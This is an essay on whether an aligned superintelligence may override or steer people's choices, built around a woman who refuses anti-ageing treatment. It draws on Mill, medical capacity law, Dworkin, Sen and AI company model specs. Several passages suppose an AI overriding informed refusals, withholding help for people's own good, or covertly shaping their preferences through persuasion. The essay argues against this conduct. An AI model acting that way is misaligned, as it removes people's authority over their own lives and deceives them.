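Philosophers distinguish two kinds of paternalism. *Soft paternalism* means stepping in to check that a choice is informed and voluntary, and preventing it if it isn't. *Hard paternalism* means overriding a choice even when it is informed and voluntary. John Stuart Mill opposed the hard kind in *On Liberty* (1859) but accepted the soft kind. He imagined an official who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. The official may grab the man if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge might collapse and still wants to cross, the official must let him.

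If Ines refused because she expected to end up like Tithonus, she would be like the man who doesn't know about the bridge. But the AI has years to act, while the official has only seconds. A woman of 61 in a rich country has very roughly a 1 in 150 chance of dying within the year, so the AI can spend a month explaining. At 95 the chance is nearer 1 in 4, so the AI should explain faster. Even then, it would rarely be justified in treating someone before talking to her.

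### What remains of Mill's case when the helper knows better

Some of Mill's arguments against interfering in an adult's life rest on the faults of the people who would interfere. An adult usually knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than other people do, and cares more about how her life goes. People who interfere tend to apply general rules that may not fit her, and often they simply dislike the way she lives. An aligned superintelligence might have none of these faults. If it did know better than she does, these arguments would give it little reason not to interfere.

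People would have a reason to restrain a superintelligence for as long as they couldn't tell whether it knew better than they did. A doctor who wrongly overrides a refusal harms one patient, but a superintelligence that misunderstood what makes a long life good, and treated everyone, would make the same mistake billions of times.

Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living so that everyone could see which worked. A superintelligence weakens this argument, because it could predict the results of many such experiments. But the argument still applies to Ines, because nobody has ever grown old among neighbours who don't age, and she would be finding out what that is like.

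Two more of Mill's arguments don't depend on ignorance. He thought that people develop judgement and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. A wiser helper makes this concern more serious, because people will be more tempted to let it decide. He also held that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if some other way would be better in itself. If the AI ended Ines's ageing against her will, it would be replacing her plan for her life with its own, even if her life went better as a result.

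A defender of hard paternalism could answer that overriding Ines's one choice at 61 would give her more control over her life, since she might gain a thousand years of further choices. But she could tell the AI the next day to stop the treatment, and it would have to either obey, having gained her one day, or keep overriding her. The argument works only if she changes her mind before then, and by that point she would be judging the treatment as someone who had started to get used to it. Joel Feinberg, who did much to develop the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, objected to weighing the overridden choice against later ones at all. He compared a person's authority over her own life to a country's sovereignty, which a foreign army violates even if it leaves soon and the country is better governed afterwards.

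Sarah Conly defends a limited form of coercion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends, as when someone who wants a long life smokes, and that governments may stop them when the benefit clearly outweighs the drawbacks. This argument might justify pushing treatment on someone who wants to live to 300 but never gets round to asking for it. It doesn't apply to Ines, because growing old is one of her ends.

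Mill made an exception for people who try to sell themselves into slavery, because he thought freedom could not include the freedom to give up all freedom. Ines's choice to die fits this exception poorly, because she would run her own life until it ended, while a slave spends the rest of his life under another person's orders. The exception fits better if an adult asks to become indestructible with no way to reverse it. An AI could turn down that request on Mill's grounds.

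### Refusing treatment that would save one's life

Doctors and judges have dealt with refusals like this for decades. Under English law, an adult who is able to decide may refuse medical treatment even if she will die without it and everyone else thinks her reasons are foolish. In a case reported in 1994, a patient in a secure psychiatric hospital refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had once had a great career in medicine. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15 per cent. The judge found that he understood the danger and could weigh it. The court barred the hospital from amputating without his consent, and the patient survived.

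A case from 2015 is closer to Ines's. A woman of 50 had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt, and her doctors thought she would probably recover if she had dialysis. She refused it because she felt she had lost her "sparkle" and she dreaded growing old. The judge accepted that many people would find her decision unreasonable but ruled that it was hers to make, and she died soon afterwards.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out how to assess whether someone can make a particular decision at a particular time. The assessment would apply to Ines as follows.

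1. *Assume that she can decide.* Anyone who thinks she can't has to show it, and an unwise choice isn't enough.
2. *Help her to decide.* The AI explains the treatment in plain words, on a day when she is well, and suggests that she bring her brother if she likes.
3. *Check that she understands the relevant facts.* She needs to know that the treatment would stop her ageing, that she could still die, that she could stop it later, and what will probably happen to her without it. She doesn't need to understand the biology.
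4. *Check that she can remember these facts for long enough to decide.*
5. *Check that she can use and weigh them.* She might fail if severe depression had convinced her that she deserved to die. She would not fail for caring more about the shape of her life than its length.
6. *Check that she can communicate her decision*, by any means.
7. *If she fails any of these checks, find out why.* She lacks capacity under the Act only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain.

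Ines would pass. If someone failed, the helper would have to act in that person's best interests, considering their earlier wishes and values and whether they might be able to decide later. A superintelligence could often restore the ability to decide. Suppose Ines refuses the treatment at 61 and has dementia at 88. The AI might be able to cure the dementia without stopping her ageing. Unless she had refused that too, it should cure her and then ask what she wants, whereas doctors today could only guess what she would have wanted.

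An AI might object that nobody could pass the fifth step, because no human can picture a thousand years of life and everyone weighs evidence badly compared with a superintelligence. In 1979 Daniel Wikler asked a similar question. If people of average intelligence may decide things for people with mild intellectual disabilities, why may a gifted minority not do the same to people of average intelligence? One answer is that competence is a threshold. Once someone can handle a decision well enough, greater intelligence gives no one else authority over her. But Wikler saw that a society also determines where the threshold lies by making ordinary life more or less difficult. If AIs made the world so complicated that no human could manage in it, everyone would fall below the threshold. To respect people's choices, an AI would therefore have to keep those choices simple enough for people to make.

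Another problem with the objection is that it applies to acceptance as well as refusal. If Ines can't validly refuse a thousand-year life because she can't imagine it, her neighbour, who can't imagine it either, can't validly accept one, and the AI would have to decide for both of them.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1989 that the riskier a decision is, the more competent a person must be to make it. Ines could lose centuries of life by refusing, but by refusing this year she mainly risks dying this year, because she can accept next year. If the standard of competence depends on risk, it should be fairly low when she is 61 and rise as she gets closer to death.

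The medical model is less useful for hardship and scarcity, because it protects people from what others do to their bodies. It would let Ines refuse to have the AI give her a cellist's skill overnight, because that would alter her brain, but it would not let her stop the AI from making cellos free.

### Keeping a cure from people for their own good

A right to refuse treatment doesn't help someone who wants treatment and can't get it. An AI that withheld a cure for ageing because it believed people need death, or kept them short of money because it believed struggle is good for them, would also be replacing their judgement with its own. In the 1840s the American obstetrician Charles Meigs opposed anaesthesia in normal labour because he regarded the pain as a healthy sign of the body's power. He was deciding for women in labour that they should have the pain, even though he didn't cause it.

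One reply is that failing to help someone isn't interfering with her, but the difference between declining to help and forbidding something shrinks as an AI becomes more powerful compared with everyone else. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives the example of a man who won't help a friend put up shelves because he thinks she should learn to manage without him. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism even though he leaves her free to do as she likes. The case is mild, since the time is his own and she can ask somebody else. If only one AI could end ageing, helping wouldn't require a similar sacrifice from it, and people would have nobody else to ask.

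A cello teacher who makes a pupil work out a fingering isn't being paternalistic in this way, because the pupil came to her for that. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance", in contrast to "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. The classroom evidence gives an AI a good reason to offer hints first, but not to keep the answer from an adult who has heard the evidence and still wants the answer.

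*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) includes a rule against withholding help in this way. It proposes teaching AIs a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which the universe is a simulation whose creator uses human lives as training data. An AI with this worldview would have a reason to protect people, because the creator might end a simulation that was no longer useful, and the AI would end with it. Habdank presents the worldview as a hypothesis to test, and nobody has yet trained a model on it.

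The obvious danger of this worldview is that, if the creator wants people to become resilient, an AI might decide that suffering is useful and let it continue, or even cause some. Habdank answers that nobody inside the simulation can know the creator's aims. The AI can see that a person is in pain, but not whether the pain serves a purpose, so it may not add adversity or withhold relief on the ground that hardship builds character.

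This reasoning also holds without the simulation, because anyone who thinks illness makes people wiser is weighing a harm he can see against a benefit he mostly can't. The reasoning is weaker for hardships such as practice, whose benefits researchers have measured. It also doesn't imply that the AI should force relief on anyone. Under the proposal, a competent person's informed refusal stands even when the help would save her life. If the AI can't find out what someone wants, for example because she is unconscious, it helps her, since she must be alive to choose anything, including to refuse help later.

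Habdank is less permissive about comfort, and lists immersive virtual worlds and endless entertainment among the things that would remove people's free will. That seems right if an AI imposes these on people, but an informed adult might ask for them. Refusing her for her own good would be the same mistake as withholding a cure.

### Fred's boxes and two stories

Yudkowsky thought that a friend who says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" has settled the matter. He based this view on human failings that a superintelligence might not share, and he held that "different precautions apply" to a genie that could grant a deadly wish.

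Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, who wanted a diamond but asked for the wrong box. A helper could advise him, open both boxes so he can look, hand him the right box, burn the wrong one, or quietly move the diamond into the box he chose. Advising Ines and showing her people who have had the treatment would respect her choice. Handing Fred the other box is like treating Ines against her will, and moving the diamond is like treating her without telling her. Fred would presumably be happy to find the diamond in the box he picked, because the diamond is all he wanted. Ines would not be happy to find she had been treated, because she wants to grow old for its own sake.

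Yudkowsky's precautions only partly protect Ines. If the AI found people's wishes too chaotic to predict, he wanted it to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Leaving the problem pending would suit Ines, since she would go on ageing. But he also wanted the AI to listen carefully for "no", which can come from the wiser people it predicts we would become. If it predicted that Ines at 300 would shout at her younger self to stop refusing, then listening for "no" might mean overruling the real Ines.

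Two science-fiction stories are useful tests for any rule about overriding people. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in an American town under orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They begin by offering a free trial. Soon they do all the cooking and driving and forbid anything that might cause an injury, so people have little to do but sit. The robots treat unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. By the end, the main character is afraid of what they will do to him if he is unhappy, so he insists that he is happy.

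The robots make it impossible to object to their help because they treat every objection as an illness. An AI would be doing the same if it saw Ines's refusal as a symptom of depression with no other evidence that she was depressed. The capacity test prevents this by requiring separate proof that something is wrong.

In Yudkowsky's "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. One eats most of its own conscious children and considers this deeply right. The other has abolished its own suffering and proposes to abolish ours. The humans want to save the alien children even if the parents object, then discover that the second species feels the same way about human pain. The story has two endings, one in which the second species changes humanity and one in which the crew blow up a star, killing billions of people, to cut that species off from the rest of humanity.

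Anyone who would stop the child-eaters needs a reason that doesn't also allow the second species to alter us. One such reason is that the alien children don't want their parents to eat them, so rescuing them protects them from others and isn't paternalism. An adult who keeps her own capacity for grief does nothing like that to anyone. This reason would protect Ines, but not a human child in pain, who is too young to refuse relief or agree to it.

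### An adviser who can win any argument

These rules all assume that Ines's answer shows what she wants. It may not if the AI can lead almost anyone to almost any conclusion by choosing which facts to mention, in what order and in what tone.

Suppose there is an even chance that the treatment would suit her. After talking to an ordinary adviser, she says yes 90 per cent of the time if it would suit her and 20 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. A yes then raises the chance that it would suit her from 50 to about 82 per cent. But if the adviser can persuade her to say yes 99 per cent of the time in either case, her yes leaves the chance at 50 per cent. Her consent would be just as sincere, but it would be evidence only of the adviser's skill. The same would be true of her refusal if the AI were built by someone who admires mortality and could persuade her to say no just as reliably in either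 case.

In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 Britons, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on political questions. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

An AI could also change what people want gradually, without arguing. If it talked to Ines every day for twenty years, it could keep mentioning cellists who were still improving at 150 and introduce her to cheerful ageless friends. At 81 she might ask for the treatment and believe she had changed her mind on her own. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so that people's choices no longer give independent evidence of what is good for them. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) goes further, arguing that satisfying a want someone else induced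 is worth less to a person than satisfying one she formed herself.

Whether an outside influence spoils a want depends on how the influence worked and whether the person was free to resist it. Perrier can't mean that every outside influence does. Ines loves the cello partly because a good teacher made her love it, but the teacher did this by letting her hear what the instrument could do, and Ines could have walked away. It would be silly to discount her pleasure because a teacher influenced it.

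In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to specify acceptable influence more exactly. They argue that people form many of their preferences by acting, choosing and using tools, so any AI that people talk to regularly will affect their preferences. They propose five constraints on an AI that is trying to improve someone's well-being. The table applies them to Ines.

| Constraint | What the AI must do | What it may not do to Ines |
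|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her goals, identity and values | Make her crave another century while she still believes a good life should end |
| Reflective endorsement | Act in ways she will still approve of later | Talk her into a treatment she then regrets |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences within set limits of where they would otherwise have been | Convert her in an afternoon, or little by little over twenty years |
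| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate | Let her think that everyone who ages gets dementia |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open the less sure it is what she wants | Press her for a final answer at 61 |

Reflective endorsement is weak by itself, because an AI could pass the test by changing Ines so that she approved of whatever it had done. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. At each step, the AI compares the preferences it expects Ines to have under its influence with those she would have under some baseline, such as very little contact with it. The gap at each step must stay within one limit, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within another.

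The second limit causes problems for people who live a very long time. Suppose learning the truth about the treatment permanently shifts Ines's preferences by 0.1 units, and the AI has a total budget of 5 units, with the shift counted again every year. The budget would run out in fifty years, even though the AI only told her something true. A designer would have to exempt changes that come from correcting mistakes, or count only new changes each year. The baseline is also a problem, because in a world run with a superintelligence's help, nobody could say what Ines would have wanted without it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. For Ines, it might be with a well-informed friend who has no stake in her answer.

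A simpler rule would let the AI influence people only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by any preferences they might come to have. Kanwal and Tran discuss a version of this rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues and explain why it fails. The rule always permits doing nothing but forbids almost everything else, because almost any action would look worse to some possible future self. Ines, for example, might come to wish she had never heard of the treatment, so the AI might not even be allowed to tell her that the treatment exists.

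No constraint can remove the AI's influence, but a designer can stop the AI from using it to steer people toward a particular answer. The AI should not choose its words by predicting which answer they will produce. It could give everyone the same description and then answer whatever Ines asked, with the same facts it would give if it hoped for the opposite decision. It should be willing to describe its methods to her, and they should still work once she knows about them. Telling her the risk of dying at her age passes this test, but waiting to talk to her until she had just come back from a funeral does not. If she agrees for a reason that she drops when she learns how the AI led her to it, the AI should not count her agreement as consent.

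### What companies tell their models

Companies already have to decide how their models should treat people who choose badly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the company's final authority on how its model Claude should behave. It says that if someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. This is close to Mill's view, although "generally" allows exceptions.

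Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or moralising. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping her find support elsewhere. Claude may change people's minds by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting their weaknesses. If Claude would be unwilling to disclose how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign.

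These are sensible rules for an assistant, but the appeal to reflection needs care because Claude judges what a person would endorse. The stakes are small when Claude is deciding whether to explain some code, but a superintelligence that used the same standard to decide whether Ines's refusal was genuine would again be consulting an idealised Ines. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, so it might not cover a specialised model built to run a health service.

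OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version in October 2026 and named human agency as one of its five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of everyone a model's actions affect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already required models to support people's ties with others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

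Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Ines's case is one of the difficult ones, because explaining the treatment to her would strengthen her ability to choose, but so, in a sense, would giving her another thousand years in which to do it.

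OpenAI does have a rule that would stop a model from treating her on that ground. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that models should not pursue it autonomously because OpenAI values human autonomy. A model that followed this rule would not start ending people's ageing just because it had concluded that they would be better off. But OpenAI also sets the limits on what the model may do, developers instruct it within those limits, and users come after both. If a health service used the model to treat a whole population, the instructions would come from the health service, and Ines might not count as a user.

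## Children, and people who want everyone to stay mortal

Ines wants to grow old herself and doesn't mind if other people don't. Her friend Paul wants everyone to stay mortal. He thinks people are gentler with one another because they will all die, and that this would change if even a few of them didn't. Other people similarly want everyone to have to strive for a living. Letting each person choose would satisfy Ines but can't satisfy Paul, because his wish is about everyone.

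Ines won't get quite what she wants either. She probably pictures growing old with her friends. If they all take the treatment, she will be the only one of them with white hair and bad knees, even though nobody has interfered with her. And a baby can't choose, so somebody else has to decide for the child.

### Counting wishes about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a wish like Paul's an *external preference*, a preference about what other people do or get. A personal preference is about what the person who holds it does or gets.

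Suppose ten people in a town of 100 want a life-extending treatment, and each would gain 8 units of welfare by living on. The other 90 don't want it, and each would lose 1 unit if anyone lived on. An AI that counts every preference would forbid the treatment, because the total loss of 90 exceeds the total gain of 80. If it counted only people's preferences about their own lives, it would allow the treatment, because the loss of 90 would no longer count.

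| The town | Effect on the ten | Effect on the others | Counting every preference | Counting only preferences about one's own life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten want treatment and 90 object | +80 | −90 | Forbid it | Allow it |
| Ten want treatment, 70 object and 20 don't care | +80 | −70 | Allow it | Allow it |
| Ten want to age and 90 want nobody to age | −80 if treated | +90 if everyone is treated | Treat everyone | Let the ten age |

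The last row matters to Ines because if the AI counts Paul's wish that other people die, it must also count other people's wish that she live, and in some towns they would outvote her.

Giving external preferences less weight would only change how many objectors it takes to stop the treatment. At half weight, 90 objectors could no longer stop it, but 161 could. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, makes the same point about a majority that hates a minority, and concludes that a liberal theory has to leave such preferences out entirely. The philosopher R. M. Hare had defended counting all preferences, arguing that a majority would need fantastically strong feelings to outweigh serious harm to a minority. But weak feelings can also outweigh that harm if enough people have them. A superintelligence might serve eight billion people, and if each were only slightly uncomfortable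 about ageless strangers, their total discomfort could be enormous.

Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because the ten would have to compete both with people who want the same resources and with people who want nothing from them but disapprove of how they live. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out Paul's wish looks more like undercounting, since it ignores what Paul cares about most. Dworkin later said he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

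Dworkin's argument is about consistency. We count everyone's preferences equally because we think people matter equally. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews, so counting his wish undermines the reason for counting anyone's. Chang thinks Dworkin overstates this, because someone can believe a theory is false and still count its supporters' wishes without contradicting herself. But an AI that did so would be in the strange position of letting ten people die for the sake of a theory it rejected, because the theory was popular.

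Paul wants everyone to stay mortal, but he wishes nobody ill and would be sad at the funerals. The economist John Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from malice or envy, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. That exclusion doesn't cover Paul's wish. If the AI leaves it out, the reason has to be that Paul wants to decide how other people's lives go, whatever his motive. The same reason would exclude kind wishes, such as the wish that strangers' children should be healthy, but this matters little because the AI already counts the children's own interest in being healthy.

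Dworkin went further and excluded personal preferences that depend on external ones. His example was someone who wants less of something so that others can have more. Suppose Ines refused the treatment because she thought the old should make room for the young. Under Dworkin's rule, the AI would give her preference no weight, and might even treat her choice as a distortion and try to correct it. Chang rejects this part of the view and is surely right to, because people are entitled to let their beliefs about how everyone should live shape their own lives.

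The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* mentions doubts about whether there is a clear line between the two kinds. Paul could say that he wants to grow old in a town where people grow old. That sounds like a wish about his own life, but he can have it only if his neighbours age too. One test is whether he would be content if people who agreed with him moved nearby. If so, the AI can help him find them. If he also needs the ten to age against their will, he is asking for them to lose their lives, even if he describes it as a wish about his own.

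A referendum wouldn't separate the two kinds of preference, because a ballot doesn't record why someone voted no. Dworkin defended individual rights partly for this reason, to protect people from majorities that may be voting on how others should live. A superintelligence could ask all voters for their reasons, but once people knew that disapproval of how others live didn't count, some would hide it by citing effects on themselves, such as worse traffic.

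### Sen's paradox

If an AI ignores external preferences, it can respect everyone's rights and still produce an outcome when everyone would have preferred a different one. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that even very weak rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome. His examples are freedoms that hardly anyone would deny. If you want pink walls, or like to sleep on your back, society should let you, even if most people would rather you didn't.

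Sen's example used two people and one copy of a scandalous novel, but a single course of treatment illustrates the same problem. Agnes and Ben are married. Agnes would like them both to grow old and die, but if one of them has to live on alone, she would rather it were her than Ben. Ben thinks leaving the treatment unused would be a terrible waste, and he most wants Agnes to have it.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
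|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes (A) | Nobody has it | Agnes has it | Ben has it |
| Ben (B) | Agnes has it | Ben has it | Nobody has it |

1. If the choice is between Agnes having the treatment and nobody having it, Agnes should decide. She prefers nobody, so *nobody* is better than *Agnes*.
2. If the choice is between Ben having it and nobody having it, Ben should decide. He prefers to have it, so *Ben* is better than *nobody*.
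3. Both of them would rather Agnes had it than Ben. By the Pareto principle, *Agnes* is better than *Ben*.

So Agnes alone accepting is better than Ben alone accepting, which is better than nobody accepting, which is better than Agnes alone accepting. Whichever of these outcomes the AI picks, another is better. If it lets each of them decide, Agnes declines and Ben accepts, though both would prefer that Agnes accept and Ben decline.

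The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested letting people trade their rights. Agnes could promise to take the treatment if Ben promised not to. Sen objected that such promises are hard to enforce, and that under Gibbard's system personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle. Chang answers that a right gives way only when its holder cares more about something else. Robert Nozick avoided the problem by proposing that people exercise their rights first and that society then rank only the outcomes still open.

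Gibbard's solution suits an AI, as long as the couple make the trade themselves. The AI shouldn't treat Agnes merely because both of them rank treating her above treating Ben. It can point out that they might both prefer a different arrangement, and leave them to talk. Agnes should also be free to stop the treatment later, even if she promised Ben she wouldn't, so the deal could never be completely binding.

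Rankings like these require each person to care more about the other's treatment than about their own, which isn't rare in a marriage, though it must be among strangers. The assumption that there is only one course of treatment is less realistic, because a superintelligence could make another. Ben would then take one, and Agnes might take the other to keep him company, which is what Ben would like best. That would remove the paradox, but Agnes would live for centuries because of Ben's choice.

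### Effects that don't depend on disapproval

Ben's choice has a real effect on Agnes, whereas Paul is only unhappy about what strangers do. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether someone would still be worse off if they never found out what the others had done. Paul would no longer be distressed, but a shortage of houses would still harm people who didn't know its cause.

In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, two-thirds of Americans thought that much longer lives would strain natural resources. Forty-four per cent agreed that the economy would be more productive because people could work longer, and 53 per cent disagreed. Seventy per cent of those who thought life-extending treatments would be good for society expected the economy to gain, compared with a quarter of those who thought they would be bad. Some people may have disliked the treatments because they expected harm,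 but others may have disliked them first and then come to expect harm. An AI could tell these groups apart by showing people better forecasts and seeing who changed their minds.

**Crowding.** In a stable population, the number of people equals births per year times average lifespan. About 130 million babies are now born each year. If that continued and people lived 1,000 years on average, the population would grow to 130 billion. To keep it near today's eight billion, births would have to fall to about eight million a year, or one for every sixteen now. At today's number of births, the population would take about seventy years to double, which would give a superintelligence time to build a great deal. But it couldn't give people very long lives and as many children as they have now while keeping the population the same size. Someone would have to give something up, and it would be unfair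 to start with people who already make room by aging and dying.

**Competition.** Some people who would rather age might take anti-ageing treatment just to keep up. A cellist of 25, for example, might have to audition against people who had practised for two hundred years. This pressure is a reason to help people who age, but a poor reason to deny the treatment to others, because extra years, unlike a purely competitive advantage, are worth having even if everyone has them. An AI could make sure that nobody needed to win an audition to pay the rent, but it could do less about prestige, which depends on ranking above others.

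The economist Bryan Caplan said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Stalin would have an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia if he had stopped ageing. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed on the same podcast. He had fitted a statistical model to records of political leaders, and estimated that dictators who didn't age would stay in power about four years longer than the current average of about twelve. Most dictators lose power to the dangerous people around them rather than to old age.

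Even if agelessness would add little to the average dictator's rule, it could greatly extend the rule of the few who matter most. In the discussion of *Forever Leaders*, Yoav Ravid points out that agelessness would not have helped Bachir Gemayel, the Lebanese president-elect assassinated within weeks of his election, but might have helped Stalin a lot. If 98 dictators out of 100 gained nothing and two ruled for another 200 years, the average gain would be four years.

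However, a dictator's death in office usually leaves the regime in place, even though most changes of leader create a chance to change it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, counted 55 dictators, eleven of them at least 69 and in declining health, and found little reason to expect democracy when they died. A death in office can still bring in a milder ruler. Soviet rule survived Stalin, but his successors released more than a million prisoners within months.

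Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of ending ageing, gives three reasons not to worry about immortal tyrants. People could still kill a tyrant, democracy is spreading, and one immortal tyrant may be better than a series of worse ones. A critic in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, replies that tyrants are already careful about their safety, even though they know they will die anyway. A tyrant with centuries to lose would presumably be more careful still. We can't rely on the spread of democracy either. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz were writing during what they called an authoritarian resurgence.

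A thought experiment in *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators* describes a country with an evil dictator, in a world where everyone has a slow, fatal disease. Hardly anyone would oppose a cure just so that the dictator would die, and the disease stands for ageing. The case for the cure is weaker if the dictator might rule the whole world forever, because he could do more harm than the cure did good. Even then, ageing is a slow and unreliable way to remove a tyrant, and it kills everyone else as well. Sandberg suggests limiting how long anyone may hold a job, perhaps to a century. Dictators would ignore such a limit, so it would have to be in place before anyone was powerful enough to ignore it.

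Ideas might change more slowly if people stopped aging. Sandberg thinks that agelessness might do more harm in universities than in dictatorships, since a professor who never retired could keep getting better at academic intrigue. The physicist Max Planck thought that new theories win when their opponents die, and there is some evidence for this. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that after an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with that scientist published more in the field, and their papers were cited unusually often. But many astronomers gave up the ancient model of the heavens within their own lifetimes. The chemist Joseph Priestley defended a theory until he died, and people remember this because his colleagues had given it up.

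Changes in moral opinion may also depend partly on deaths. Opposition to same-sex marriage in the United States fell by about ten percentage points between 2001 and 2011, while about 25 million Americans died. Deaths alone could explain the fall only if nearly everyone who died had been an opponent and nearly everyone who came of age was a supporter. Neither was true, so many living people must have changed their minds. An ageless society would probably lose some of its ability to correct itself, though its people would at least have younger brains than old people have now.

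### Amish schools and cochlear implants

Parents make choices for their children that would be outrageous if made for another adult, and courts have had to decide the limits of that authority. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers, whose communities live apart from modern society for religious reasons, stopped sending their children after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each. In 1972 the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers by six votes to one (Teaching American History, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*).

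Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that high school would take Amish children away from their community at the age when they learn its work and prepare for adult baptism. He thought one or two more years would add little to the practical training they got at home. The state worried about children who later left the Amish, but Burger saw no evidence that they became a burden on anyone. Justice Byron White was less sure that the Court could ignore the children who left. According to Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, White pointed out that many Amish children did leave and had to make their way like everyone else.

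Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and overlooked the children's. He wrote that "it is the future of the student, not the future of the parents," that was in danger, and he wanted the court to ask the children what they wanted. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, notes that three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed. One of them, Justice Potter Stewart, said that nothing in the record suggested the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. But only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified.

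Burger also said that the fathers would have lost if their reasons had been philosophical, like Henry David Thoreau's for going to live by Walden Pond. An American court may need that distinction because the Constitution protects religion, but an AI would have no reason to copy it. A girl whose parents refuse a treatment on her behalf loses the same thing whether their reasons come from the Bible or from Bernard Williams.

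The dispute about cochlear implants is closer to medicine. An implant sends signals from a microphone directly to the hearing nerve, which lets many deaf children learn to understand speech. In 1990 American regulators approved the device for children as young as two, and the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision. Many deaf people see themselves as a community with its own language, and don't think deafness is a defect that surgeons should repair. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so people outside the community usually make the choice. In 2000 the association softened its position and accepted that parents could make an informed choice for or against an implant.

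Waiting until the child can decide doesn't work here, because children learn spoken language best when they are very young. An adult who has been deaf from birth and gets her first implant at 18 will usually gain much less from it. A child with an implant can still learn to sign and can switch the device off, so the implant leaves her more choices, but only if her parents also let her learn sign language. Implants work better for some children than for others, and a child who can't follow speech and has never learned to sign may have no full language at all.

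### A right to an open future

Joel Feinberg gave these arguments a general form in 1980. Children have some rights they can't use yet, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, and adults must hold these rights in trust for them. An adult can violate such a right years in advance. Someone who cut off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk where she likes, though she can't walk yet. Feinberg therefore thought a child should reach adulthood with as many options open as possible, so that she could choose among them herself.

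Claudia Mills and other critics object that every upbringing closes some options. A child who plays football every afternoon won't become a concert pianist, and one who tries a different activity every week won't get very good at any of them. Parents who teach a child to question everything make it hard for her to have a faith she never thinks to question. Ines might have become a gymnast if her teacher hadn't started her on the cello when she was small, but nobody thinks the teacher wronged her.

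The objection defeats the idea that parents should keep as many options open as possible, but not a child's more modest right to reach adulthood with a good range of lives available and the ability to change course. A couple who bring up their daughter to believe that a good life is one that ends are shaping what she will want, as all parents do. Making sure that she could never have the treatment, whatever she came to want, would be different because it would take away her ability to change course.

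In the simplest case, parents who refuse a cure for ageing take almost nothing from their child, because nobody would stop a seven-year-old from growing up and an 18-year-old has lost very little to ageing. The AI can wait until the child is old enough to decide, then ask her. Her parents may tell her what they think, but they may not stop her from learning that the treatment exists or from talking to people who have had it. Waiting answers Douglas's complaint better than a hearing at 14 would, because she doesn't have to defy her parents while she still depends on them.

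The case changes if the treatment works only when it starts early. Suppose a child must have it by the age of ten but can reverse it at any time as an adult. Refusing then closes an option for good, while accepting leaves both open, roughly as a cochlear implant does for a deaf child who also learns to sign. The AI should treat her, even if her parents object, and later explain to her how to start ageing. Her parents would lose something real, because their daughter would grow up knowing that her mortality was optional. But if she went untreated and asked them at 40 why she was getting old, they would have no good answer. If the treatment could never be reversed, either choice would close an option for good, and I would not expect people to agree on which to close. The AI would still have some reason to treat her, because she could later choose to die, whereas without treatment she could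 not choose to live on.

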